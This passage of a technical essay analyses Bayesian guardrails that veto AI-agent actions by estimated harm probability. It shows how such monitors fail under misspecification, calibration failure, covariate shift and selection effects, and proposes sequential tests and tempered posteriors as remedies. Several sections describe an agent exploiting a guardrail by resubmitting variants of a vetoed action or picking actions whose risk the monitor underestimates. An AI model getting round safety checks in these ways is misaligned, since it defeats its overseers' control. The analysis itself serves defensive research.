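Theories that differ about something harmless may also differ about harm. Suppose that a nightly job on the company's servers finishes on time on half of all nights, at random. Under theory A, the job has a 60% chance of finishing on time, and deleting a backup has a 0.1% risk of harm. Under theory B, these figures are 40% and 20%. The agent deletes no backups for now, so the only data come from the nightly job. A guardrail that uses the posterior average with a threshold of 1% would allow a deletion whenever on-time nights outnumber late ones by at least eight, and veto it otherwise. Its verdict on the same deletion would keep changing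 forever. The intervals between changes can become extremely long, so a developer could see the same confident verdict for years before it changed.

Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties cause similar trouble for a long time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider two theories that give heads a 20% and an 80% chance. If the true chance is 60%, the 80% theory fits better, but there is still about a 10% chance that the 20% theory is ahead after 50 tosses. If the 80% theory were exactly true, that chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Grünwald and van Ommen also mention a 2007 conjecture that such ties explain why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees tend to be overconfident.

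### When the posterior misses the best-fitting theory

When the list of theories is infinite, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the best-fitting theory, even if only one theory fits best. Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) for a problem in which classifiers predict a yes-or-no label. As in the running example, the problem mixes two kinds of case, and the theories don't account for the difference.

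In one version, 30% of the cases are easy and 70% are hard. One good classifier is wrong in 20% of cases of either kind. Infinitely many bad classifiers are always right on easy cases but guess on hard ones, so each is wrong 35% of the time overall. To apply Bayes' rule, Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a theory by adding an error rate, which they assume is the same for every case. This assumption is standard but false for the bad classifiers.

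Among infinitely many guessers, some have been right on every hard case so far. As the number of cases grows, the first such guesser is further down the list, where classifiers have less prior weight. Its prior weight falls by about 0.70 bits per case, where one bit is a factor of two. The good classifier's errors reduce its likelihood by about 0.72 bits per case. Because the good classifier loses more per case, a lucky guesser has more posterior weight once the sample is large enough.

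The guesser is wrong on 35% of new cases, but by the time its record is poor, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record. So the Bayesian prediction's error rate never approaches 20%, however much data arrives. In this construction, the error rate can come close to 36% when the best classifier's is 20%, and close to 4% when the best classifier's is 1%.

The example is artificial because it needs an infinite list of theories and a prior that falls slowly along it, although Grünwald and Langford say that people often use such priors in practice. They also show that a different learning method finds the good classifier from the same prior and data. So the log contains enough information to find that classifier, but Bayes' rule with these theories doesn't find it.

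Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. In their main experiment, an outcome depends on four inputs plus random noise. The candidate theories use between 0 and 50 inputs, and all assume the noise has the same variance everywhere. In reality, a coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or "easy". At an easy point, the outcome and all the inputs are exactly zero, with no noise. The candidates include a theory with the right four coefficients, which is also the one that fits best.

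The posterior took a long time to concentrate on the best-fitting theory. Over the first 100 data points, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best-fitting theory. The most probable models used far too many inputs, and the posterior was overconfident, with actual errors larger than predicted. These results are averages over 30 runs. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took much more data with up to 100 inputs to choose from than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points, which made the model correct, Bayesian inference performed very well and the extra inputs made almost no difference.

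The easy points cause the trouble because the posterior average is a mixture of many theories. Near the easy points, the mixture predicted the outcome with very little variance, so its log-likelihoods were excellent on half of the data. Its predictions were poor elsewhere, but it lost less log-likelihood there than it gained near the easy points. The mixture therefore had a better log-likelihood than any single theory on the list, even though most of its weight was on theories that predicted badly.

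After about 90 points in one run, the mixture had beaten the best-fitting theory by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, if the model and prior were right. A developer who tracked this margin would have had a clear warning of misspecification. Checking the posterior once may not be enough, since the coin example shows that it can seem perfectly settled at any given moment.

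In the published version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) say that their findings "contradict the folk wisdom" that a wrong model leads Bayesian inference to the closest available theory. They also say that experiments with finite lists cannot prove a permanent failure. The effect is smaller but persists if the easy points vary slightly. They propose giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

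These experiments don't involve an AI agent, but an agent's log is similar in that it contains many routine actions with predictable outcomes and a few actions with outcomes that are hard to predict. A guardrail with a long list of complex theories could improve its log-likelihood on the routine actions by making worse predictions about the others.

### What is left of the harm bound

Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to a list of theories that omits the true one. In the adapted result, the combined posterior weight of the best-fitting theories tends to 1. They mention no further conditions, but Grünwald and Langford's example suggests that an infinite list needs some.

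For a finite list with one best-fitting theory, τ°, the harm bound can be restated too. The two-line proof for a true theory needs only a candidate that eventually has the largest posterior weight, and τ° is now that candidate. Let h stand for a theory's harm probability and τ̃ for the cautious theory, as before. After enough data,

h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ°).

The guarantee is valid, but it compares two false theories. To conclude that the real risk is below the threshold, one would also have to know that τ° doesn't underestimate that risk. As the rare actions show, a theory can fit the log well overall and still underestimate the risk.

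Suppose that the running example has twenty theories, with harm rates from 0.1% to 2% in steps of 0.1%, and equal priors. After the 10,000 actions, the posterior looks like this:

| Harm rate | Posterior weight | In the credible set at α = 0.0004? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8.3% | yes |
| 0.3% | 72.6% | yes |
| 0.4% | 18.4% | yes |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | yes |
| 0.6% | 0.007% | no |
| 1% | about 10⁻¹³% | no |

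The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of weight and harm probability, which here is the 0.3% theory. The credible set gives a higher estimate, 0.5%. Both are below a 1% threshold, so both guardrails allow the rare actions, which cause harm 30% of the time. If one of the twenty theories were true, the credible set's estimate would stay at or above the true harm probability throughout the run with a probability of at least 99%.

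For dependent data, the bound relied on a positive lower limit on the true theory's weight, but the best-fitting theories have no such limit. In the nightly-job example, A and B fit equally well, yet B's weight drops to 0.03% when on-time nights lead by 20. At α = 0.0004, B then leaves the credible set, and the harm estimate for deleting a backup falls from 20% to 0.1%. B returns when the lead shrinks and later drops out again.

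One response is to add a margin for the model's errors. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) describes a decision rule that replaces a theory's estimate with the worst estimate under any distribution within a divergence ε of that theory. If the truth is within ε of the best-fitting theory, the rule does not underestimate the true value in the long run.

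In the running example, the true process has a divergence of about 0.014 per action from the 0.3% theory. If ε is set to this value and the proportions of the two kinds of action are known, the worst-case estimate for the rare kind is about 36%, above the true 30%. But the worst-case estimate for the common kind is about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would veto every action in the log. The right ε is also unknown in practice, because calculating it requires knowing the true process. The paper describes ε as the decision maker's "fear of model misspecification".

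### A guarantee that needs no true theory

One guarantee for Bayesian predictions holds for every possible sequence of data. It concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to what happened. If a guardrail puts the risk of harm at 0.3%, its log loss is 0.003 when no harm follows and 5.8 when harm does.

Suppose that the guardrail predicts each outcome with the posterior average. The probabilities it gives to the successive outcomes multiply to the probability that the whole mixture of theories gives to the data:

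M(D) = the sum of P(τ) × P(D | τ) over all theories

All the terms are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For every theory τ on the list, M(D) ≥ P(τ) × P(D | τ). Taking negative logarithms turns products into sums and gives

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of τ + ln(1 / P(τ)).

This derivation makes no assumption about where the data came from, so the result holds even if the data depend on each other, change over time, or come from an opponent who wants the guardrail to fail. With twenty theories of equal weight, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the best theory by more than ln 20, or about 3, even after a billion actions.

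Grünwald and van Ommen cite a related bound by Andrew Barron on expected log loss, which also holds when the model is completely wrong. The bound explains how their regression could have good log loss but poor predictions. They conclude that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

Jewson reviews a similar defence of the posterior itself. Of all the ways to weight the theories, the posterior minimises the sum of the average log loss on the data and the divergence of the weights from the prior. This gives the posterior a clear meaning even when no candidate theory is true, but only for someone who accepts log loss as the measure of success.

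Log loss is a weak measure for rare harms. Over the log in the running example, the 0.3% theory has a total loss of about 204, while a theory with separate harm rates for the two kinds of action would have had a loss of about 61. The bound keeps the guardrail's loss within 3 of the 0.3% theory's, but it gives no guarantee relative to the second theory because it compares the mixture only with theories on the list. Over 10,000 actions, the two theories' losses differ by only 0.014 per action, which is easy to overlook in an average.

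If the two-rate theory were on the list, the guarantee would be more useful, but it would still allow some serious mistakes. If this theory is true and has a prior weight of 1%, the mixture's total log loss can exceed the theory's by up to ln 100, or about 4.6. Each time the guardrail puts the risk of a rare action at 0.3%, it loses an extra 1.13 on average, so the guarantee allows about four such mistakes. With a prior weight of 10⁻³⁰, it allows about 61, and 18 of those actions would cause harm on average. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each harm is, which log loss does not measure.

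Log loss penalises extreme confidence, since a theory that gives harm one chance in a million has a loss of 13.8 when the harm occurs. But many tiny errors can outweigh one large one. Suppose one theory gives a disastrous action a 0.1% risk when the right figure is 30%. If the disaster happens, the theory's loss is 5.7 higher than if it had said 30%. Another theory is right about the disaster but gives each of 10,000 harmless actions a needless 0.06% risk. These errors add slightly more than 5.7 to its total loss, so Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the theory that missed the disaster.

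## Why calibration on past actions may not carry over to new ones

The log-loss guarantee compares a guardrail with the best theory on its list, over data that have already arrived. People who rely on the guardrail need to know about the next action, which may be unlike the earlier ones. A theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) implies that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run, but this certainty comes from the Bayesian's own model and would be just as strong if the model were wrong.

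### A Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated

Dawid considers a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning each forecast comes from conditioning a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather on what has happened so far. A guardrail that uses the posterior average works the same way, with harm in place of rain. Its single distribution is the mixture of all its theories, weighted by their priors.

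Suppose an inspector picks some of the days, such as every Monday or every day with a forecast near 30%, and compares the average forecast on those days with the share of them that were rainy. The inspector may use anything the forecaster knew beforehand to pick a day, but not that day's weather. According to the theorem, if the inspector's rule picks infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the share of rainy days tends to zero with probability 1.

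The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. Let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows the day before, Y − F is zero on average, because F is the forecaster's own average for Y. Now divide the error on the nth chosen day by n, and add up the results. The variance of this sum can never exceed

¼ × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

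so the sum settles at a finite limit. By a standard lemma, the plain average of the errors must then tend to zero.

The result depends on Y − F averaging zero under the forecaster's own distribution, so "with probability 1" means probability 1 according to the forecaster. In the harm bound's proof, a similar cancellation held because the true theory generated the data. Here, no assumption connects the forecaster's distribution to the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but likely to be proved wrong within days.

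The running example shows the same thing. An inspector who picks out the 100 rare actions in the log of 10,000 will find that all 30 harms fell among them. Under each of the guardrail's single-rate theories, the 30 harms are scattered over the log at random, so the probability that they all fall among those 100 actions is about 10⁻⁶², however the theories are weighted.

Dawid recognises that the theorem applies to the real world only if the model does. If the true theory is among the candidates and the prior covers them all, the forecasts will be calibrated under mild conditions, so a clear failure of calibration discredits the whole model. He also shows that the usual check is weak. A forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of other days, will end up forecasting the overall frequency of rain. These forecasts pass the check as long as that frequency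 converges, even if rainy days come in clusters. Checking only the days that follow a rainy day would reveal the mistake.

An obvious response to a poor record is to adjust the forecasts. If it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the next 30% forecast could be read as 20%. Dawid finds this sensible but incoherent, because the forecaster had already seen that record when making the new forecast. He thinks the conflict is harmless for "a constructed statistical system" such as a program for medical diagnosis, since people use these systems tentatively and replace them when their predictions don't match reality. A guardrail is such a system, but someone outside it has to monitor its record, and they can learn that it underestimates harm only from harms that have already occurred.

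### Forecasts that no prior can rescue

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. He takes any prior and supposes that the true chance of rain depends on its forecast. If the forecast x is at most ½, the true chance is x + ½, and otherwise it is 1 − x, so no forecast is ever right. For example, when the forecast is 0.3%, the true chance is 50.3%.

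Mark Schervish showed in the same year that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that these sequences are still sparse in a sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) answers with a topological measure of size, which doesn't depend on a forecaster's probabilities. By this measure, the sequences on which a given system is calibrated are negligible. In his proof, two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. Whatever one player does, the other can ruin the forecaster's record at every turn by choosing snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and no snow otherwise.

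This result has little practical importance for weather forecasting, since the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. It matters more for a guardrail because an agent can learn which actions get through and propose more of them, making the outcomes depend on the guardrail's estimates. Belot mentions that forecasters who randomise can win some versions of the game, so the result doesn't rule out every defence.

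In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, Schervish writes that the purpose of induction is to learn from the past, and that it is unclear "what role, if any, calibration has to play". Draper argues in *Coherence and calibration* that Bayesian work needs both. Draper's view fits a guardrail better, because a 1% veto threshold protects people only if actions with a harm estimate below 1% cause harm less than 1% of the time.

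A much stricter form of calibration would be enough. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sets of forecasts that meet his full criterion must eventually agree with each other. He therefore treats the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities, but only relative to the information used. So for a guardrail that can't tell the two kinds of action apart, 0.3% can be the correct probability in this sense until the proportions of the two kinds change.

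### When the mix of actions changes

Covariate shift, one of the mildest forms of distribution shift, occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome, given the input, stays the same. For the guardrail, this means the agent proposes some kinds of action more often, but each kind remains as dangerous as it was before.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that under such a shift, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the theory that gives the data the highest probability, remains the best method for large samples if the model is right. If the model is misspecified, the past data must be reweighted.

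The reason is easy to see from the divergence, as Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains. A theory's average divergence from the truth is

Σ (share of actions of kind k) × KL(pₖ‖qₖ),

where pₖ is the true harm rate of kind k and qₖ is the rate according to the theory. If the theory is right about every kind, all the terms are zero, and the sum stays at zero whatever the shares are. If no theory is right about every kind, the shares determine which mistakes count most, so a change in the shares can change which theory fits best.

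In the running example, the best-fitting single rate is always the overall harm rate, so it moves with the share of rare actions. A theory with one rate for each kind would fit perfectly in every row of this table:

| Share of rare actions | Best-fitting single rate | Best-fitting pair of rates | Divergence of the 0.3% theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0% and 30% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 3% | 0% and 30% | 0.12 |
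| 50% | 15% | 0% and 30% | 0.57 |

Suppose that, after the 10,000 logged actions, half of the agent's proposals are of the rare kind. Now 15% of its actions cause harm, but the guardrail still gives each of them a 0.3% risk and admits it. The guardrail keeps learning from the outcomes, but the old log holds the estimate down. With many single-rate theories and a fairly even prior, the posterior average is close to the total number of harms divided by the total number of actions. After n more actions, it is about

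(30 + 0.15n) / (10,000 + n).

The estimate reaches the 1% threshold when n is 500, after the agent has caused about 75 more harms. The delay grows in proportion to the log, so after a million actions with the old mix, the agent would take about 50,000 more actions and cause about 7,500 more harms before the estimate reached 1%. Once it does, the guardrail vetoes every action, including the common ones that never cause harm.

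Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each past observation by its kind's new share of proposals divided by its old share. The rare kind has gone from 1% to 50% of proposals, so each rare action in the log gets a weight of 50. Each common action gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The weighted log then has 1,500 harms in 10,000 actions, which immediately gives the right overall rate of 15%. But the estimate is less stable, since one more or one fewer harm among the logged rare actions would move it by half a percentage point. With moderate amounts of data, Shimodaira recommends weights between these and equal weights.

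Weighting requires the operator to know the new mix and tell the kinds apart. With that information, the operator in this example could get better estimates by using a separate rate for each kind, since 15% is wrong for both. Weighting is more useful when there are too many features to model separately. Some conformal methods use the same weights to adjust the threshold instead of the estimate.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend the result to limited amounts of data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. With a misspecified model, plain maximum likelihood can fail to find the theory that best fits the new mix, however much data it gets, in some cases where the weighted version succeeds. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a limit on how large the weights can be. No such limit is possible if the agent starts doing something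 that never appears in the log, because there are no records of it to reweight and the weight would have to be infinite.

Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is correct, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The shift can still make the estimates less accurate, because the old data may contain little information about the actions that matter now. In their bound, the extra loss on the new mix is proportional to the trace of I_T I_S⁻¹, divided by the number of observations. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new mixes, which measure how much a typical observation reveals about the unknown rates. For a theory with one rate for each kind of action, the trace is the sum of each kind's new share divided by its old share. With no shift, the trace is 2. In the running example, it is 0.5/0.01 + 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5, so the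 guardrail would need roughly 25 times as much data to be equally accurate on average.

Ge and colleagues argue that the correct-model case is increasingly relevant because modern models have enough parameters to approximate almost anything. This is a reasonable hope, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified. Whether a model is approximately correct also depends on the mix. The 0.3% theory looked close to the truth on the old log, but its divergence from the truth is 40 times larger on the new mix. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) adds that researchers have mostly studied large, flexible models under the assumption that they contain the truth. Much less is known about how these models behave under a shift when that assumption is false.

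### Selection among admitted actions

The shift in the running example could easily come from the agent itself. Both kinds of action get the same estimate, so the guardrail does nothing to discourage the dangerous kind. If rare actions bring more reward, an agent that learns from its rewards will gradually take them more often.

Even if the mix of candidates never changes, people who pick the best of several options using imperfect estimates tend to pick one whose estimate was too favourable. The outcome therefore disappoints them on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from a 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised that paper's figures upwards in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the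 options' true values are 1 apart, it is still 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. With 30 equally good options, it would be about 2.

A veto threshold has a similar effect. Suppose every action an agent is considering has a true risk of 2%, and the guardrail's estimate for each is 0.8%, 2% or 3.2%, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail admits only the third of the actions estimated at 0.8%, so every action the agent carries out is 2.5 times as risky as estimated.

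The standard remedy is Bayesian. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts that both the 2006 paper and a similar one published a year later used hierarchical Bayesian models, which pull extreme estimates back towards what is typical of the group. In the example, a Bayesian who knew that all the actions carried a 2% risk would report 2% for each, whatever the noisy signals were, and the guardrail would veto them all. In general, if the model is right, actions given a 0.8% risk cause harm 0.8% of the time, even when they were chosen for their low estimates. But this correction depends on the prior being right about how risky the candidates tend to be. If the agent starts searching among much riskier candidates, the correction will be too small.

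Even a guardrail with a correct model can underestimate harm if the agent knows something the guardrail doesn't. Dawid's inspector had to choose days using only what the forecaster knew, but an agent doesn't have that restriction. It might have read a note saying that one backup is the only copy, while the guardrail receives only the backup's name and date. Estimates that are right for backups in general can then be much too low for the ones the agent picks, unless the guardrail's theories also describe how the agent chooses.

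Repeated attempts add to the problem. Let m be the guardrail's miss rate, the probability that it admits a harmful action. If the agent, or a search process that works for it, submits k harmful candidates and the guardrail's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

| Harmful candidates | m = 5% | m = 1% | m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
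| 5 | 23% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |

With a 5% miss rate, the guardrail has a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 harmful candidate actions. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26%. This can happen without any bad intentions if the agent treats a veto as an obstacle and tries slightly different versions of the same action.

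Independence is an assumption, and errors caused by misspecification usually violate it. At the other extreme, the guardrail might make the same mistake on all 20 candidates or on none. The probability that at least one passes is then only 5%, but if one passes, all 20 do, and an agent that discovers the gap can use it repeatedly. In the running example, the miss rate for the rare kind is 100%, so the first attempt succeeds.

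### What a record without harm can show

An operator might prefer to ignore the model and estimate the harm rate from the agent's record. If an agent has taken n actions without causing harm, the 95% upper bound on its true harm rate is about 3/n. The probability of a clean record at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Surgeons use this rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* when n is above 30.

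By this rule, it takes about 300 harmless actions to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, and 3 million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, limits the rule to independent trials with a constant probability. An agent that changes what it does breaks the second condition, so a record without harm is evidence only about the mix of actions it covers.

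Harm estimates for rare kinds of action are hard to check even without a distribution shift. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a thousand calls with that mix pass without harm, the overall harm rate is probably below 0.3%. But only about eight of those calls were irreversible, so their harm rate could still be as high as 31%. To lower that limit to 1%, an operator would need about 37,500 calls in total, all harmless. Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence about the actions that matter most, because a large error confined to 0.8% of actions barely changes the average.

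Bayesian estimates still suffer from the shortage of data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event has never happened. Suppose a kind of action has been harmless all 60 times it was tried. A uniform prior on its harm rate gives an estimate of 1/62, or 1.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.5/61, or 0.8%, and the guardrail would allow it. The paper also advises against using the upper 95% limit as the estimate, since trying to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. For example, a guardrail that did this could block a new and safer repair procedure while allowing an older one with a long record of occasional harm.

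### The missing outcomes of vetoed actions

The record also lacks outcomes for vetoed actions, since they were never taken, and a longer record won't fix this. Operators can discover underestimates of harm from the outcomes of admitted actions, but they can't discover overestimates that led to vetoes.

This gap weakens even the reassurance that Dawid's theorem gave within the model. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a coherent Bayesian who knows every earlier outcome when making each new assessment always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

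Once the guardrail in the running example vetoes every action, no more outcomes arrive, so its harm estimate stops changing. Even if the agent went back to proposing only harmless actions, the guardrail would block them all until someone intervened.

Statisticians have methods for missing outcomes. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) explains that, if the known features of a case account for which outcomes are missing, the problem becomes one of covariate shift. A guardrail meets this condition because it bases its decisions on known features. But one family of methods fills in the missing outcomes from a model, and it works only if that model is right. Reweighting the observed cases fails if the guardrail always vetoes a certain kind of action, because no cases of that kind are observed.

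The direct solution is to let a small random sample of vetoed actions go ahead, ideally on a copy of the system where harm can be undone. The results would show whether the guardrail is too cautious and could also reveal that a once dangerous kind of action has become safe. On a live system, this means knowingly allowing some actions that may well be as dangerous as the guardrail estimates.

### Testing a stated harm rate as outcomes arrive

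Commenting on Dawid's paper, Kadane asks what finite run of events should persuade a forecaster that their forecasts are miscalibrated, since no finite run proves anything about a long-run limit. Dawid answers that an event should cast doubt on the model if someone specified it in advance and the model gave it a probability near zero, but he doesn't say exactly how to choose the event.

The supermartingale argument that Bengio and colleagues use for the true theory's weight can be turned into such a test. Imagine a gambler who bets against the guardrail. The guardrail's stated harm probability for an admitted action is q, and the gambler suspects a higher rate, r. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each harmful action multiplies the stake by r/q, and each harmless one multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − q). If the true probability is p, the stake changes on average by a factor of

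p × r/q + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − q).

This equals 1 when p = q and is less than 1 when p is smaller. So if the guardrail never underestimates, the stake never rises on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator can check it after every action and raise the alarm at 20. The test does not require independent actions or a constant mix, and q can be different each time. The agent can choose its actions in any way, as long as p is the probability of harm given everything known at that moment.

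In the running example after the shift, q is 0.3% and the true rate is 15%. If the gambler bets on r = 15%, a harm multiplies the stake by 50 and a harmless action multiplies it by 0.85. A single harm sets off the alarm if it comes within the first six actions, which happens 62% of the time. Otherwise, the second harm usually sets it off. The posterior average needed about 75 harms to cross the threshold because it pooled the new data with a long old log, while the test compares the stated rate only with what has happened since the bet began.

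This comparison favors the test, because the gambler started at the right moment and bet on the right rate. A bet on 15% that ran throughout the old log would have lost almost its entire stake by the time of the shift. The gambler could instead spread the stake over all possible starting times, with a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) for the bet that starts at the kth action. The portion for action 10,001 is about 10⁻⁸, so it has to grow by a factor of 2 billion before the total reaches 20. That takes about 47 actions and 7 harms. Dividing the stake among ten possible rates, including 15%, would add about five more actions. The test is then much slower, but still far quicker than the posterior.

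Before the shift, a test on all actions together would not have detected the problem, because the overall rate of 0.3% was correct. A separate test on the rare kind would have found it early. When the gambler bets on the true rate, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 1.13 for each rare action. Even if the operator divided the stake equally among 1,000 groups of actions, the test would raise the alarm after only about nine rare actions, with two or three harms. Testing many groups therefore requires little extra data. As with multicalibration, though, this works only if one of the listed groups picks out the dangerous actions.

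None of these tests can raise an alarm until at least one harm has occurred and been recorded, because a harmless action always reduces the stake of someone betting that the guardrail underestimates harm. An operator might accept that delay when the harm is a deleted file with a copy elsewhere. But suppose the guardrail puts the risk of an irreversible disaster at one in a million per action when the true figure is one in a thousand. The first disaster would come after about a thousand actions on average, and a test betting on the true rate would almost certainly raise the alarm right after it.

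## Tempered posteriors as a repair

Grünwald and van Ommen proposed a remedy for their regression failures, which is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises each theory's likelihood to a power η (eta) before combining it with the prior:

P_η(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η / (the sum of the same product over all theories)

At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the weights stay at the prior. Values between 0 and 1 slow learning, and values above 1 speed it up. A very large η puts nearly all the weight on whichever theory fits the log best.

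The data shift the log odds between two theories by η times the ordinary amount. In the backup example, sixteen harmless deletions cut the odds on theory B (20% risk) by a factor of 35. At η = 0.5 the factor is √35, or about 5.9, the same as for eight deletions at η = 1. Theory B then keeps 14% of the weight instead of 2.8%. This raises the average estimate from 0.65% to 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold vetoes the deletion. It would take 28 harmless deletions for the guardrail to allow it, compared with 14 under the ordinary posterior.

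If A or B is true, this only costs time. Tempering is meant for cases where neither is.

### Why a power of the likelihood

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the formula from the trade-off already described between log loss and divergence from the prior P, which needs no true theory. With L(τ) = −ln P(D | τ) as a theory's total log loss, they look for the weights Q that minimise

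η × (the average of L under Q) + KL(Q‖P).

A line of algebra turns this into

KL(Q‖P_η) − ln (the sum of P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η over all theories).

The second term doesn't depend on Q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when Q is the tempered posterior. Bissiri and colleagues also prove that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same answer as updating on both at once only if the penalty for moving away from the prior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

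The argument supports the form of the rule but does not determine the value of η. Bissiri and colleagues take η to be fixed at 1 for log loss and need to choose it mainly for other losses, whose scale is arbitrary. They offer several ways to set it, such as asking an expert how many observations the prior is worth, but do not recommend one over the others.

Their framework also allows a guardrail to replace log loss with another loss, such as one that counts a missed harm fifty times as heavily as a false alarm. That could change which theory gets the most weight, but the guardrail still could not distinguish the rare actions from the common ones in the running example, because every theory there treats them alike.

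### The central condition

A reason to choose η below 1 comes from learning theory. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, study what they call the central condition. Let τ° be the best-fitting theory and let p_τ(z) be the probability that theory τ gives to an observation z. For log loss, the condition at η is that, for every candidate τ,

the average of [p_τ(z) / p_τ°(z)]^η ≤ 1,

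where the true process determines how often each z occurs. If the condition holds at some η, it also holds at every smaller one.

When the true theory is on the list, τ° is that theory, and at η = 1 its probabilities cancel, just as they did in the proof of the harm bound. When it is not on the list, the average can exceed 1. Take the coin from the earlier discussion of near ties, where one theory gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the true chance is 60%. The 80% theory fits better. The ratio of the other theory's probability to its own is ¼ for heads and 4 for tails, so the average at η = 1 is

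0.6 × ¼ + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75.

Lowering η pulls both ratios towards 1, and the average falls to exactly 1 at η ≈ 0.29. How much tempering the condition requires depends on how close the two theories are to a tie:

| True chance of heads | Largest η that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.29 |
| 51% | 0.03 |
| 50% | none |

van Erven and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent, when a best-fitting theory exists, to a statement about mixtures. At η = 1 it says that no mixture of the candidates fits the truth better than the best single candidate. The coin violates this, because a mixture with two-thirds of its weight on the 80% theory predicts heads 60% of the time, which is exactly right. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression violates it too, since the posterior average there had a better log loss than any single theory. A set of theories that already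 contains all its own mixtures meets the condition at η = 1 even if every theory in it is false.

### The credible set works again, for the wrong theory

The central condition is what the harm bound's proof needs once realizability is gone. Write W for the inverse of the tempered weight of τ°. Dividing the formula for the tempered posterior through by the term for τ° gives

W = (1 / P(τ°)) × the sum over all τ of P(τ) × [P(D | τ) / P(D | τ°)]^η.

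A new observation z multiplies each term of the sum by [p_τ(z) / p_τ°(z)]^η. By the central condition, this factor is at most 1 on average, so neither the terms nor W rise on average, and the inverse weight is again a supermartingale.

The rest of the argument still holds. By Ville's inequality, the weight of τ° stays above δ times its prior throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, τ° then stays in the credible set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least h(τ°). If the data depend on one another, the condition must hold at every step, given the history.

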